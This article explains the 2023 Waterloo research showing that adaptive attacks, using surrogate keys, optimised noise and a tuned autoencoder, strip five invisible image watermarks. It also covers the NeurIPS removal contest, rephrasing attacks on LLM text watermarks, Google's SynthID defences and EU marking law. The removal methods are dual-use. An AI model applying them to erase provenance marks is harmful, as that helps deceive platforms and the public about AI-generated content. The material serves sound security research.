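# Adaptive attacks on image watermarks: the 2024 Waterloo result and what it means for AI provenance

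## What is an invisible image watermark, and when does it count as robust?

*Leveraging Optimization for Adaptive Attacks on Image Watermarks* (Lukas, Diaa and colleagues, 2023) showed that someone who knows how an invisible image watermark works can remove it without its secret key and with little loss of image quality. The four researchers, all at the University of Waterloo in Canada, defeated all five watermarking methods they tested.

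An invisible watermark is a signal added to an image so that a matching detector can find it but people cannot see it. Companies that run image generators add one so that others can later establish a picture's provenance, or where it came from, and in particular which AI system made it. A social media platform or news agency that finds the signal can label the picture as AI-generated.

*Identifying AI-generated images with SynthID* (Gowal and Kohli, 2023) explained why Google wanted a hidden signal in addition to visible logos and metadata. Anyone can crop a visible logo out of a corner. People can also strip out signed metadata, a tamper-evident record of origin attached to the file, and ordinary editing can lose it. A signal in the pixels is copied with the image even when the metadata is not. Marking laws, above all in the EU, now rely on the same idea.

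### Key, message and verification

A watermarking scheme has three procedures. Key generation produces the watermarking key, the secret needed to embed a watermark and check for it. Embedding takes the key and a message, usually a short string of bits, and alters the generator or adds a step after it so that every generated image carries the message. Verification uses the key to read a message from an image and compares it with the one the provider embedded.

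The provider has to verify a watermark from a single image, without knowing the prompt that produced it or having a clean copy to compare it with. The decoder outputs a string of bits that may be the embedded message, possibly damaged, or may be meaningless, and the provider needs a rule for deciding which.

That rule is a statistical test. Take a message of 32 bits, the length Lukas and colleagues used for three of their five methods. The decoder extracts 32 bits from any image at all, marked or not. If the image is unmarked, those bits have nothing to do with the message, so each one matches with probability one half and about 16 match by luck. The p-value is the probability that luck alone would produce at least as many matches as the provider observed. For *k* matches out of *n* bits:

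$$p = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}$$

The Waterloo team counted a watermark as present when p fell below 0.01, following Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Tree-Ring Watermarks*, the source of one of the five methods. For a 32-bit message the numbers run like this:

| Bits matched, of 32 | p-value | Watermark found? |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.57 | No |
| 20 | 0.11 | No |
| 23 | 0.01003 | No, by a hair |
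| 24 | 0.0035 | Yes |
| 28 | 0.00001 | Yes |

An attacker therefore does not need to erase the whole message. A freshly marked image, read without errors, matches all 32 bits. If an attack corrupts nine of them, the other 23 still match, but the image passes as unmarked.

Tightening the threshold makes this worse for the provider. At a false-positive rate of 0.01, a platform that checks a million unmarked pictures can expect to mislabel thousands of them, so a real service would want a much stricter threshold. But if the provider tolerates only one false alarm in a million, a 32-bit message needs 30 matches, and the attacker has to spoil just three bits. Longer messages ease the problem, but Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) found in *A Recipe for Watermarking Diffusion Models* that image quality fell as they lengthened the message.

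An image that matches none of the 32 bits is as improbable as one that matches all of them, but the test above does not flag it. A two-sided version does, because it also looks for the message with every bit flipped. The Waterloo team ran this version as an extra check.

Researchers compare methods by their detection rate, the share of watermarked images that a detector recognises when it wrongly flags 1% of unmarked ones. This is written as TPR@1%FPR (true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate). If the detector has lost the signal, the rate is about 1%, because it flags marked images as often as unmarked ones. With the one-sided test, the rate can fall further, even to zero, if an attack flips so many bits that fewer match than would by chance.

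### The five methods

A provider can watermark a finished image by slightly changing its pixel values, which researchers call post-hoc watermarking. A semantic watermark instead changes how the model generates the image, so there is never an unmarked original.

DWT, named after the discrete wavelet transform, adds a watermark to a finished image. It represents the image as coarse shapes plus finer detail and hides bits by adjusting some of the larger numbers in that representation. DWT-SVD adds a matrix factorisation called singular value decomposition and hides each bit in the resulting values. Both methods are in *invisible-watermark*, a public code library on PyPI, and are among the default choices in the software repository for Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator.

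RivaGAN, the third method in that library, uses neural networks instead of hand-designed mathematics. Zhang, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues (2019) designed it for video and described it in *Robust Invisible Video Watermarking with Attention*. One network hides the bits and another reads them back. Both networks share a component that learns which bits suit which parts of the picture, favouring objects and textures that survive editing.

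WDM, the method of Zhao and colleagues, uses a trained encoder to embed a bit string in all the training images. A generator trained on those images then reproduces the string in everything it makes. The Waterloo team estimated that retraining Stable Diffusion this way would take 150 to 1,000 days on one graphics processor, so it applied the encoder to finished images instead. As tested, four of the five methods were therefore post-hoc. Zhao and colleagues had not retrained Stable Diffusion this way either. They trained it to produce a preset picture, such as a QR code, in response to a secret trigger prompt, which identifies the model but leaves its other images unmarked.

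Tree-Ring is the exception because it has no bits to count. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. Wen and colleagues write a pattern of concentric rings into the frequencies of that starting noise, then run the model as usual. To check a picture, the provider runs the model backwards to recover an approximation of the starting noise and measures how far it lies from the ring pattern. The p-value is the probability that the noise recovered from an unmarked picture would be at least that close by chance.

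### What robustness means

A watermark is robust if it stays detectable unless the image is substantially degraded. The definition makes an exception for degraded images because anyone can defeat a watermark by painting the picture black, but a black picture deceives no one. A robust watermark prevents an attacker from removing the signal while keeping the picture looking good.

None of the five methods comes with a proof of this, so researchers test it, usually with a list of ordinary edits. Wen and colleagues used six: a 75-degree rotation, heavy JPEG compression, cropping, blurring, added noise and a change of brightness. Averaged over these edits and the untouched images, the detection rate on Stable Diffusion was 9% for DWT, 26% for DWT-SVD, 45% for RivaGAN and 69% for the ring version of Tree-Ring. The older methods did badly even though these edits weren't designed to remove watermarks.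 The library's own page similarly reports that its watermarks survive JPEG compression and noise, but fail when someone halves the image's size or rotates it by 30 degrees.

Lukas and colleagues tested a comparable list of edits and called them ineffective at removing the watermarks. The two results look contradictory, but part of the difference is probably due to the severity of the edits, and part is due to how the Waterloo team judged the attacks. They measured both how many watermarks each attack removed and how much it changed the image's appearance, and found that no ordinary edit evaded detection while preserving quality.

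On either reading, a good score on these tests shows that a watermark survives edits its designer could prepare for, but it shows little about whether the watermark would survive an attacker who has studied the method. Blurring and cropping are non-adaptive attacks, meaning generic changes that take no account of how the watermark works. The designer knows the list in advance and can build for it. Tree-Ring uses a pattern of rings because rotating a ring leaves it unchanged. Zhang and colleagues applied random cropping, rescaling and simulated compression between RivaGAN's two networks during training so that the networks would learn to handle those edits.

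An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the watermarking method it targets, but without the secret key. The attacker can search for the change that most disrupts detection while altering the picture least, and there is no reason to expect a blur or a crop to work nearly as well. RivaGAN came closest of the five methods to facing such an attacker before release, because its training included a network that tried to remove the watermark. But the designers built that network themselves, and it could change each pixel by no more than 0.01 on a scale from -1 to 1.

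Cryptographers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the attacker knows the method, so it is fair to assume the same when testing watermarks. Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should stay secure even if the opponent knows everything about it except the key. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) notes that watermarking does not meet this standard by default, because a detector in the hands of third parties discloses information that helps them remove or forge the mark. The assumption is realistic for DWT, DWT-SVD and RivaGAN, whose code is free to download.

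Wen and colleagues considered this point and thought Tree-Ring had an advantage because checking for the rings requires the generator's own parameters. An outsider without them could neither attack the detector directly nor find out whether an edit had worked. That argument holds only if the outsider has no good enough substitute for those parameters.

### Adaptive attacks before 2023

Hidden marks have a long record of failing tests. Petitcolas and Anderson (1998), in *Weaknesses of copyright marking systems*, showed that attackers could remove the first generation of hidden copyright marks or make them unusable, and proposed a common benchmark. In the same period, the University of Cambridge's *StirMark*, a program for testing robustness, "more or less reliably" made marks unrecognisable for every tool its author could find. Because this one generic program was enough, attackers didn't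 need an adaptive attack.

Designers responded by focusing on robustness. In *Watermarking Security*, Furon, Cayre and Fontaine describe a field where robustness experiments became more and more impressive while security "received little attention". Another article with the same main title, *Watermarking security*, proposed measuring security by how many marked items an opponent must observe before he can estimate the secret key. This measure makes sense if the opponent needs the key, but the later Waterloo attack worked without it.

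The practice of testing against an informed attacker came from research on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated ten methods that other researchers had proposed for detecting such images. One detector caught 98.5% of altered pictures of handwritten digits when the attacker was unaware of it, but when the attacker had full access to it, every attack succeeded with only about 10% more distortion.

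Carlini and Wagner also tested an intermediate case, in which the attacker knows how the defender built the detector but does not have the trained copy. Someone attacking a watermark without its key is in roughly the same position. The attacker trains a substitute detector in the same way and alters images to fool it, hoping they will also fool the original. Against the toughest of the ten defences, 90% of the altered digits that fooled the substitute also fooled the original. Carlini and Wagner advised anyone proposing a defence to show that it withstands an attacker who knows about it, and to report the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, the measure watermark researchers now use as their detection rate.

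*Fraternal Twins* (2017) pointed out that a watermark detector draws a boundary between marked and unmarked signals, much as a classifier separates classes, and that attacks and defences developed for either could apply to the other.

Lukas, Jiang and colleagues at Waterloo (2021) tested eleven watermarks for image classifiers in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a survey. These watermarks are embedded in a model rather than in images, so that the model's owner can recognise a stolen copy. None of the eleven withstood every attack. No single attack from the existing literature defeated all eleven, but combinations of attacks did.

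Several of the attacks were adaptive, each exploiting the weak point of a particular scheme. DeepSigns, for example, stores its message in the activity of a network's hidden neurons. Shuffling the neurons scrambles the message without changing the classifier's answers. Shuffling doesn't work against DAWN, which deliberately gives false labels for a small share of queries, so the team submitted several variants of each image and averaged the replies, which tends to cancel out the false label.

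In their later paper on image watermarks, Lukas and colleagues described these attacks as "handcrafted" and said that they did not scale. Someone had to find the time to invent a new attack for each new scheme, so a watermark could look robust for years only because nobody had designed an attack against it.

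## How did the Waterloo attack work, and what did it find?

Lukas and colleagues wanted to replace that inventive work with computation. They expressed the goal of an attack as a formula, then used an optimiser, a program that adjusts numbers step by step to raise a score, to search for the attack that scored highest. The formula is the same for every watermark. Someone testing a new scheme still has to know how it works and choose a type of attack, but the optimiser finds the details.

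### What the attacker has to work with

In the attack scenario, a provider sells access to a large image generator. Users send prompts and receive watermarked pictures, but never have access to the model itself. The attacker is one of these users and wants to publish the provider's pictures without anyone detecting their origin.

The attacker knows which watermarking method the provider uses and how it works, but has neither the watermarking key nor the message. The attacker also has no access to the provider's detector, so cannot check whether the watermark survived in an altered picture. This is a harder position than in *Evading Watermark based Detection of AI-Generated Content* (Jiang, Zhang and Gong, 2023), where the attacker could use the provider's detector. But the Waterloo attacker can prepare everything offline, even before the provider starts using the watermark.

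To prepare, the attacker needs a surrogate generator, an openly available image model that they can inspect and modify. Lukas and colleagues assumed that the surrogate makes worse pictures than the provider's model, since an attacker with an equally good open model would use it and avoid the watermark. They also assumed that the attacker can download ordinary photographs and captions, cannot afford to train a generator from scratch, and pays the provider for every picture.

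The gap in quality between the two models affects what should count as a successful attack. In the talk *Adaptively Robust and Forgery-Resistant Watermarking*, Lukas (2025) proposed that an attack succeeds only if the result escapes detection and is still better than anything the attacker could have made with open models alone. The image paper used a simpler measure, which was how closely the attacked picture resembles the watermarked one. If the watermarked picture is better than open models could make, a near-copy that escapes detection passes both tests.

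### The objective

In slightly simplified notation, the formula is:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau'}\Big[\mathrm{Verify}\big(A_\theta(x),\,\tau',\,m\big)+Q\big(A_\theta(x),\,x\big)\Big]$$

Here *x* is a picture watermarked with key *τ′* and message *m*, and *A* is the attack, which turns one picture into another. The optimiser adjusts *θ*, the numbers that define the attack. Verify is the p-value from the provider's test, so a high value means the test finds no evidence of the watermark. *Q* measures how similar the picture looks before and after the attack.

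The attacker has to do well on both terms at once, because blacking out the picture would remove the watermark but ruin the image, and leaving it untouched would keep the watermark.

The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over all the keys the provider might have chosen. The attacker does not know which one the provider chose, so the best plan is an attack that generally works against such keys.

A score lets a tester compare attacks and keep improving them. If an attack succeeds, it shows that the watermark can be broken. But the optimiser searches only within the type of attack the tester picked, so a failed attack is much weaker evidence that the watermark is safe, because a better attack may exist.

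### Surrogate keys

The attacker cannot optimise this formula directly, because evaluating it requires a key and the provider's key is secret. For some methods the key also depends on the provider's generator, which the attacker cannot inspect.

Optimisers of this kind also need gradients, which show whether slightly increasing each adjustable number would raise or lower the score. Calculating them requires tracing the effect of a small change through each step of the detector. This is impossible in some detectors, called non-differentiable, because a small change to the picture has no effect on the output until it suddenly has a large one.

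The attacker solves both problems with a surrogate key. They run the watermarking method's key-generation procedure on the surrogate generator. This produces a key of the same kind as the provider's, but one the attacker knows. If gradients cannot pass through the resulting detector, the attacker trains a neural network to do the same job, which allows them to compute gradients.

How much work this takes depends on the watermark. In RivaGAN and WDM, the key is itself a neural network that extracts the message, so the attacker just trains one from scratch. A Tree-Ring key only specifies which frequencies of the starting noise hold the pattern, so making one requires no training, and gradients can already pass through the model when it is run backwards. Only DWT and DWT-SVD need the extra step, in which the attacker watermarks pictures with random messages and trains a network to recover the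 messages.

The formula averages over all possible keys, which would be slow if each key took hours to make. The Waterloo team found that a single surrogate key was enough, which they took as a sign of a design flaw in the watermarks. They could check this because they acted as both attacker and defender. A real attacker, like someone using Carlini and Wagner's substitute detector, could not confirm in advance that what fools the copy will also fool the original.

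### Noise and the autoencoder

Lukas and colleagues optimised two types of attack. The simpler one, adversarial noising, changes each pixel by no more than a small fixed amount. The optimiser chooses changes that make the message extracted with the surrogate key differ as much as possible from the one extracted from the unaltered picture. It has to run again for each picture.

The other attack, adversarial compression, uses an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which one compresses a picture into a smaller set of numbers and the other rebuilds the picture from them. Every copy of Stable Diffusion contains an autoencoder, so an attacker with a surrogate generator already has one. The rebuilt picture always differs slightly from the original. The attacker tunes the autoencoder on pictures watermarked with the surrogate key until the rebuilt versions look the same but the message can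 no longer be read from them. The tuned autoencoder then works on any number of new pictures without further optimisation.

### How the team tested the attacks

The team used Stable Diffusion 2.0 as the provider's model and the older, weaker version 1.1 as the surrogate. For each of the five watermarks, they drew three secret keys at random and averaged the results. They measured detection on 1,000 images and overall image quality on 5,000.

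The researchers ran seven non-adaptive attacks for comparison, including blurring, compression and rotation. Only the two adaptive attacks removed a watermark while preserving the picture.

The team counted an attack as successful if it pushed the detection rate below 10%. Where several attacks managed this, they reported the one that changed the picture least:

| Watermark | Best attack | Detection rate after attack | Change in appearance (LPIPS) |
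|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | Noise | 5.2% | 0.032 |
| WDM | Autoencoder | 2.0% | 0.056 |
| DWT | Autoencoder | 0.8% | 0.077 |
| DWT-SVD | Autoencoder | 1.9% | 0.075 |
| RivaGAN | Autoencoder | 6.3% | 0.073 |

A detector that guessed at random would score 1%, so the attack effectively removed the DWT watermark and nearly removed those of WDM and DWT-SVD. A trace of the RivaGAN watermark remained. If someone posted 50 treated RivaGAN pictures, and each had an independent 6.3% chance of detection, the detector would flag at least one about 96% of the time, compared with about 40% for 50 unmarked pictures. A platform might therefore still find signs of watermarking by checking whole accounts, but it could tell little from any single picture.

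The autoencoder also defeated Tree-Ring, but the table lists noise because it did so with less damage to the image, changing no pixel by more than 2 of the 255 brightness steps.

### Did the pictures still look good?

The last column of the table gives the LPIPS score (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), a measure of how different two pictures look. Identical pictures score zero, and higher scores mean a more noticeable difference. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) introduced the score in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* as an alternative to comparing pictures pixel by pixel, where a blurred photograph counts as almost unchanged although any viewer would notice the blur.

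LPIPS feeds both pictures into a neural network trained for another visual task, such as recognising objects, and compares the network's internal activity. To make the comparison match human perception, the researchers collected 484,000 judgments from people, most of whom were asked which of two distorted image patches was closer to an original. Because people do not always agree, a typical person would score about 74% at matching these judgments. Image-recognition networks scored between 67% and 69% even before any adjustment, and older measures scored about 63%.

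LPIPS is better than earlier measures, but it only roughly approximates human judgment, and there is no agreed score at which a change becomes visible. It also somewhat understates the visible changes made by the autoencoder attack, because the Waterloo team tuned the autoencoder to keep this score low.

The Waterloo researchers had other evidence that the damage was invisible. They printed sample pictures with close-ups of high-contrast areas, where damage is easiest to spot, and reported that the autoencoder left no new visible flaws. They also checked two standard measures, and neither changed significantly. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares a large set of generated pictures with a set of real ones, and the CLIP score measures how well a picture fits its prompt. Both are fairly coarse and could miss small flaws in individual pictures, so the sample pictures, which readers can judge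 directly, are better evidence.

The choice of measure also matters for the non-adaptive attacks. LPIPS compares a picture with its original, so it may penalise a slight rotation that a viewer wouldn't mind. In *WARP*, Abud, Yakushev and colleagues (2026) noted a similar problem with other measures that compare against the original. They tested 32 watermarks against 34 attacks, and no watermark withstood every attack. Rotation and cropping were among the most destructive. So was rebuilding a picture with a large modern generator, which uses no knowledge of the watermarking method but often alters the picture significantly.

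### How much did the optimisation matter?

An autoencoder discards some detail whenever it rebuilds a picture, so it might have removed the watermarks without any tuning. To test this, Lukas and colleagues ran the pictures through the original, untuned version, which defeated only DWT. After tuning, a single pass defeated all five methods. Since the two versions differ only in the tuning, this is the paper's clearest evidence that knowledge of the watermarking method made the difference.

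Noise was far less effective against the four methods other than Tree-Ring. The table below gives detection rates at increasing noise limits, with the autoencoder for comparison. The first figure in each cell is for the ordinary one-tailed test and the second for the two-tailed test:

| Watermark | Noise, up to 2 steps of 255 | Noise, up to 6 steps | Noise, up to 10 steps | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
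| WDM | 99.9% / 99.0% | 68.0% / 68.7% | 29.9% / 36.9% | 2.0% / 1.8% |
| DWT | 79.1% / 75.0% | 50.2% / 49.5% | 0.0% / 57.3% | 0.8% / 0.5% |
| DWT-SVD | 99.5% / 99.0% | 0.0% / 23.3% | 0.0% / 11.8% | 1.9% / 2.5% |
| RivaGAN | 99.9% / 99.9% | 96.3% / 96.6% | 67.0% / 63.3% | 6.3% / 5.7% |

Noise at the limit that defeated Tree-Ring barely affected WDM, DWT-SVD or RivaGAN. Stronger noise defeated DWT-SVD and DWT, but only once it was visible. Even at 10 steps, it had not brought WDM or RivaGAN below 10%, so an attacker would need still more noise.

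The team's explanation is that WDM and RivaGAN keys vary more. Each training run produces a network that may hide its bits differently, so noise aimed at the attacker's network can miss the places the provider's network uses. The team did not explain why the autoencoder did not have this problem. One plausible reason is that it rebuilds the whole picture and so disturbs many hiding places at once.

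### Two-tailed detection

The zeros in the table show that the noise attack sometimes overshot and flipped every bit of the message, because the optimiser was maximising the difference from the original.

Jiang, Zhang and Gong proposed two-tailed detection to catch flipped messages as well. Against the strongest noise, it raised the detection rate for DWT from 0% to 57.3%. This is higher than the rate at 6 steps, so beyond a certain point, adding noise made the watermark easier to detect with this test. For DWT-SVD, the rate rose only from 0% to 11.8%, but that put it back above the team's 10% limit. The test does not apply to Tree-Ring, which has no bits to flip.

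Two-tailed detection made almost no difference against the autoencoder. The rates stayed between 0.5% and 5.7%, which suggests that this attack leaves most messages close to random, with about half the bits wrong. Neither test can distinguish such a message from one extracted from an unmarked picture. Lukas and colleagues concluded that a real attacker would always choose the autoencoder, so the improved test offers little protection in practice.

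### Cost and code

Lukas and colleagues gave several figures for the computing time the attack needs. In the abstract, they wrote that reducing detection to 6.3% or less takes under one GPU hour (one graphics processor running for an hour). In their conference slides, they put the optimisation at under 15 minutes. But in the paper's appendix, they wrote that making a surrogate key for WDM or RivaGAN takes about four GPU hours.

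These figures are compatible only if the lower ones leave out the time needed to make the key. According to the appendix, tuning the autoencoder takes less than ten minutes and optimising the noise takes less than a second per picture. But the 6.3% in the abstract is the result for RivaGAN, and an attacker starting from scratch cannot reach it in an hour, so four hours is the fairer figure for that method.

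The whole RivaGAN attack would cost a little over $8 at the price of $2 per GPU hour that Lukas assumed in his 2025 talk. Training a Stable Diffusion model would take nearly a thousand times as long, even at the lower end of the team's estimate. The attacker pays for the key and the tuning only once, however many pictures they remove watermarks from. These figures exclude the skilled labour needed to build the attack, which the researchers expected to be substantial for a real system.

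Lukas and colleagues did not release their code publicly, partly to keep that labour necessary, but they offered to consider individual requests for the code and trained models. They saw no known security impact in publishing the paper itself, since its targets were academic systems and nobody could yet rely on providers' watermarks. The paper describes the attacks in detail, so withholding the code slows a capable attacker but does not stop one. It also means that other researchers must ask for the code or rebuild the attack to check the results. Two of the four researchers later made a different choice for text watermarks. With *Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models*, Diaa, Aremu and Lukas publicly released the models they had tuned to evade them.

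## Does the result carry over to other watermarks and to those in use?

The Waterloo team ran all five watermarks on its own computers, and none was part of a company's live system.

The provider's generator and the attacker's were both versions of Stable Diffusion. The team chose the two public versions with the largest reported difference in quality, but a company's private model may differ far more from anything an attacker can download. The choice of generator matters little for DWT, DWT-SVD, RivaGAN and WDM, which, as tested, mark a finished picture. But Tree-Ring's detector runs the generator backwards, so an attack on it works only if the attacker's generator behaves enough like the provider's. The Tree-Ring result is therefore the most likely to weaken against an unfamiliar model. Lukas and colleagues did not establish how different the two generators could be before their attacks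 failed.

The WDM result is also limited because the team stamped the mark onto finished pictures instead of training a generator to produce it. A mark learned by a generator might be fainter and so easier to remove, but the experiment did not test this.

The attacker also knew each algorithm, and the team ran each one with the settings its designers recommended. The team did not test an attacker who knew only the outline of an algorithm.

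The study may understate the danger in one respect, because the team tried only two types of optimised attack. They did not test inpainting, in which a generator repaints part of a picture, or more powerful image editors, and they expected that these could make attacks more effective.

### Why was one surrogate key enough?

Lukas and colleagues blamed the watermarks' design for allowing an attack prepared with one key to work against another. They argued that if key generation were random enough, such an attack should fail, even if the attacker had the provider's exact generator.

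The noise attack partly supports this diagnosis, since it largely failed against RivaGAN and WDM, whose keys the team thought were more random. The autoencoder did defeat both, but only after tuning with the attacker's own key, so the attacker's and provider's keys apparently have something in common even in these two methods.

Whatever the key, a watermark's bits must be hidden where people will not notice them, and there may be so few such places that an attack can disturb them all. In that case, more random keys would help less than the diagnosis suggests, although they could still make attacks more expensive. An attacker who needed ten RivaGAN keys would spend about 40 GPU hours making them, or $80 at the price Lukas assumed in his talk. The team did not test a redesigned watermark, so the diagnosis remains a hypothesis.

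### Does secrecy protect a watermark?

An attacker who does not know the watermarking algorithm cannot make a surrogate key. Lukas and colleagues therefore wrote that companies that do not disclose their algorithms, such as the image-generation service Midjourney, "prevent adaptive attackers altogether", but warned that anyone who obtained this information might be able to attack these companies too.

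That makes secrecy a fragile defence. A provider can switch to a new algorithm after a leak, but pictures already in circulation keep the old mark. The secret also becomes harder to keep as more companies share a watermark, because details could leak from any of them. Voss (2026) reported in *Google SynthID Detector Verifies OpenAI and Nvidia Content* that Google's detector now covers media from two other companies.

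Secrecy also doesn't protect against a generic attack that works on unfamiliar watermarks. A contest at NeurIPS 2024, a large machine-learning conference, tested how good such attacks had become. *A Technical Report on “Erasing the Invisible”*, by Ding, An and colleagues, is named after the contest and lists 2,722 submissions from 298 teams.

In the contest's black-box track, entrants received watermarked images and no information about the method. In the beige-box track, the organisers disclosed the watermarking method but not its settings or the generator. Across both tracks, the top five teams removed the watermark from at least 89% of images on average while keeping visual quality high.

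The winning team came from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi and included Lukas, who had moved there. Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues (2025) reported in *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* that the detector still recognised 4.3% of their black-box images and 3.7% of their beige-box images. Each track had 300 images, so these were 13 and 11 images, and knowing the method made no measurable difference to the winners' removal rate. The third-placed teams left 8.7% detectable in the black-box track and 12.7% in the beige-box track. The comparison between tracks is rough, because each had its own images and the watermarks may not have been equally hard to remove.

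The contest was easier than a real attack in that entrants could check their scores up to five times a day, whereas the Waterloo attacker got no feedback. The black-box entrants started with less information than the Waterloo attacker, but they could get some of what they lacked from the images. Shamshad and colleagues found that many carried recognisable traces of how they had been marked. Keeping the algorithm secret therefore removes one route of attack, but "altogether" overstates the protection it gives.

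The beige-box track also extended the Waterloo result to StegaStamp, a neural-network watermark that the Waterloo team had not tested. Half of the track's images carried a modified version of StegaStamp, and half carried a variant of Tree-Ring. The winners defeated StegaStamp with a tuned autoencoder.

### Text watermarks

Text watermarks work differently, but the same approach defeated them. A typical scheme uses a secret key to favour certain words as a language model writes. The detector checks whether those words appear more often than expected by chance. These watermarks are also entering commercial use. Bergmann (2026) reported in *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here’s what you need to know* that Anthropic had announced in August that future Claude models would watermark their text.

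Diaa and colleagues kept the Waterloo objective but tuned a small open language model to rephrase text instead of using an autoencoder. They never used the provider's key, detector or watermarked text. Across four watermarks, the tuned models escaped detection at least 96.6% of the time when tested against the same method used in training. Preparing an attack took under seven GPU hours and cost less than $10. Additional tests, including one on the text version of Google's SynthID, gave consistent results.

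The tuned models also escaped detection at least 94.3% of the time on watermarks they had not been tuned on. In a separate test with a larger provider model, an untuned model with 7 billion parameters escaped one watermark 61.8% of the time, while versions of it tuned on other watermarks escaped 90.9% to 97.6% of the time. Tuning on a known method therefore helped against an unknown one, which is further evidence against relying on secrecy.

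This finding may not apply as strongly to images. Diaa and colleagues suggested that their attacks carried over because all the text watermarks they studied act on the choice of individual words or word fragments. Image watermarks are more varied, since some alter pixels and others alter the noise from which the image is generated. The measure of quality was also imperfect, because the researchers relied mainly on another language model to rate the rephrased text and acknowledged that its ratings might not match human judgment.

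### Google's aims for SynthID

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public account of a watermark in large-scale use. By October 2025, Google had used the watermark it describes on more than ten billion images and video frames. This hidden mark has since become more important because Google now lets users remove the visible one (Bonk, 2026, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*).

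Like RivaGAN, SynthID uses one neural network to add the mark to a finished picture and another to detect it. Gowal and colleagues published this outline and the general training objective, which would help someone train a similar pair of networks, though the pair might not be similar enough for an attack developed on it to work on SynthID. They expected attackers to use such substitute models, among other tools, and warned that openly releasing related models could make the private ones easier to attack.

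They also separated two properties that the Waterloo definition of robustness combines. They used "robustness" to mean surviving everyday changes, such as compression, cropping and photo filters, and "security" to mean resisting people who deliberately try to remove a mark, forge one or steal the system's secrets.

Gowal and colleagues wrote that perfect security is impossible. Their main goal was to make black-box attacks, in which the attacker cannot see inside the models, computationally infeasible at scale. An attacker who spends days removing the watermark from a single picture would not defeat that goal, although a single fake can do harm. The Waterloo autoencoder would seriously threaten that goal if it worked on SynthID, because removing the watermark from each additional picture takes almost no computation.

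The goal also depends on how much access outsiders have. In 2025, Google offered its verification service only to trusted testers, but anyone can now check a picture through Gemini, Search or Chrome, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*.

### SynthID's defences

Adversarial training is the defence most relevant to the Waterloo attack. Developers alter marked images in ways chosen to fool the detector, then train it to recognise them. Lukas and colleagues had similarly urged designers to use their attacks during development. But a detector that resists many kinds of attack is less accurate or needs a more visible mark, and Gowal and colleagues described the underlying problem as largely unsolved.

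They reported that SynthID withstands weak, off-the-shelf tools that rebuild images, including autoencoders. This gives limited assurance because the Waterloo autoencoder needed tuning to defeat four of its five targets.

Randomness protects against attackers who compare pictures. Similar pictures should carry different marks, but the same prompt and random starting point should always give the same marked picture, so that an attacker who generates it twice finds no difference to study. This protection does not directly address the Waterloo diagnosis, which was about how much marks vary between keys.

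SynthID also ties each mark to the content of its picture. During training, the developers penalised marks that still worked after being moved to another image. This makes forgery harder, such as copying a mark from an AI-generated picture onto a real photograph to discredit it, but offers less protection against removal.

Finally, Google can update the detector when it learns of a new attack, but it cannot change the marks on pictures already in circulation. An update helps only if some of the watermark signal survives the attack. A better detector might make better use of the trace that the Waterloo autoencoder left in RivaGAN pictures, but DWT pictures may have had no signal left to recover.

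As a backup, Gowal and colleagues explored storing a compact description of each generated picture and searching for close matches. This could identify a picture that had lost its watermark, but false matches and storage costs grow with the database.

### What the tests of SynthID show

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a version available to partner companies, on 10,000 photographs. They applied 30 common changes, including rotation, compression, photo filters and overlaid text, first at random strengths and then at the harshest setting in each range. They set the detector to wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked images, a stricter standard than the 1% in the Waterloo study. The strongest competitor overall was WAM, an open model from Meta:

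| Changes applied | SynthID-O detected | WAM detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| All 30, random strength | 99.98% | 90.62% |
| All 30, harshest setting | 99.72% | 83.37% |
| Combinations of changes, harshest setting | 98.06% | 55.96% |

SynthID-O also left the fewest visible flaws in a study with human raters, so a more obvious mark does not explain these rates. The results are strong evidence that ordinary editing and sharing will rarely erase the watermark.

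These figures provide little evidence about deliberate removal, because all 30 changes are non-adaptive, even at the harshest setting. Gowal and colleagues said that they used red-teaming, in which testers try to break a system, to find relevant attacks, and that they ran automated tests against those attacks. But their main results include no detection rates for them. The figures may also differ for the version that Google uses on its own images.

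There is little outside evidence. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) reported in *MARKNULL* that all 20 SynthID-marked images they attacked escaped detection when checked through Gemini, but a sample that small is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 86%.

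## What does the result mean for laws that rely on watermarks?

Lukas and colleagues proposed no law or policy, but they did say that anyone who claims a new watermark is robust should first test it against attacks like theirs. In their ethics statement, they called watermarking experimental and wrote that providers used it at their own risk. They mentioned government only once, in their introduction, where they cited President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI and described detecting deepfakes as one of its main goals. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

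Lawmakers in the EU and California have since made hidden marks compulsory. There is no evidence that the Waterloo result influenced those laws, and any implications it has for them are inferred. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the EU's guide to marking AI output by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, refers to "scientific reports" on the limits of single marking techniques but doesn't name any.

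### The EU marking duty

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide systems for generating images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a form that software can read and make it detectable as AI-generated. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", given the type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

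The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December 2026 for those already on the market, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) put the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

In its guidelines on the article, the European Commission (2026) defined reliability as accurate detection under normal conditions and robustness as accurate detection under varying conditions, "covering both common alterations and adversarial attacks". A watermark that survives compression and cropping but not deliberate removal therefore meets only part of the robustness requirement.

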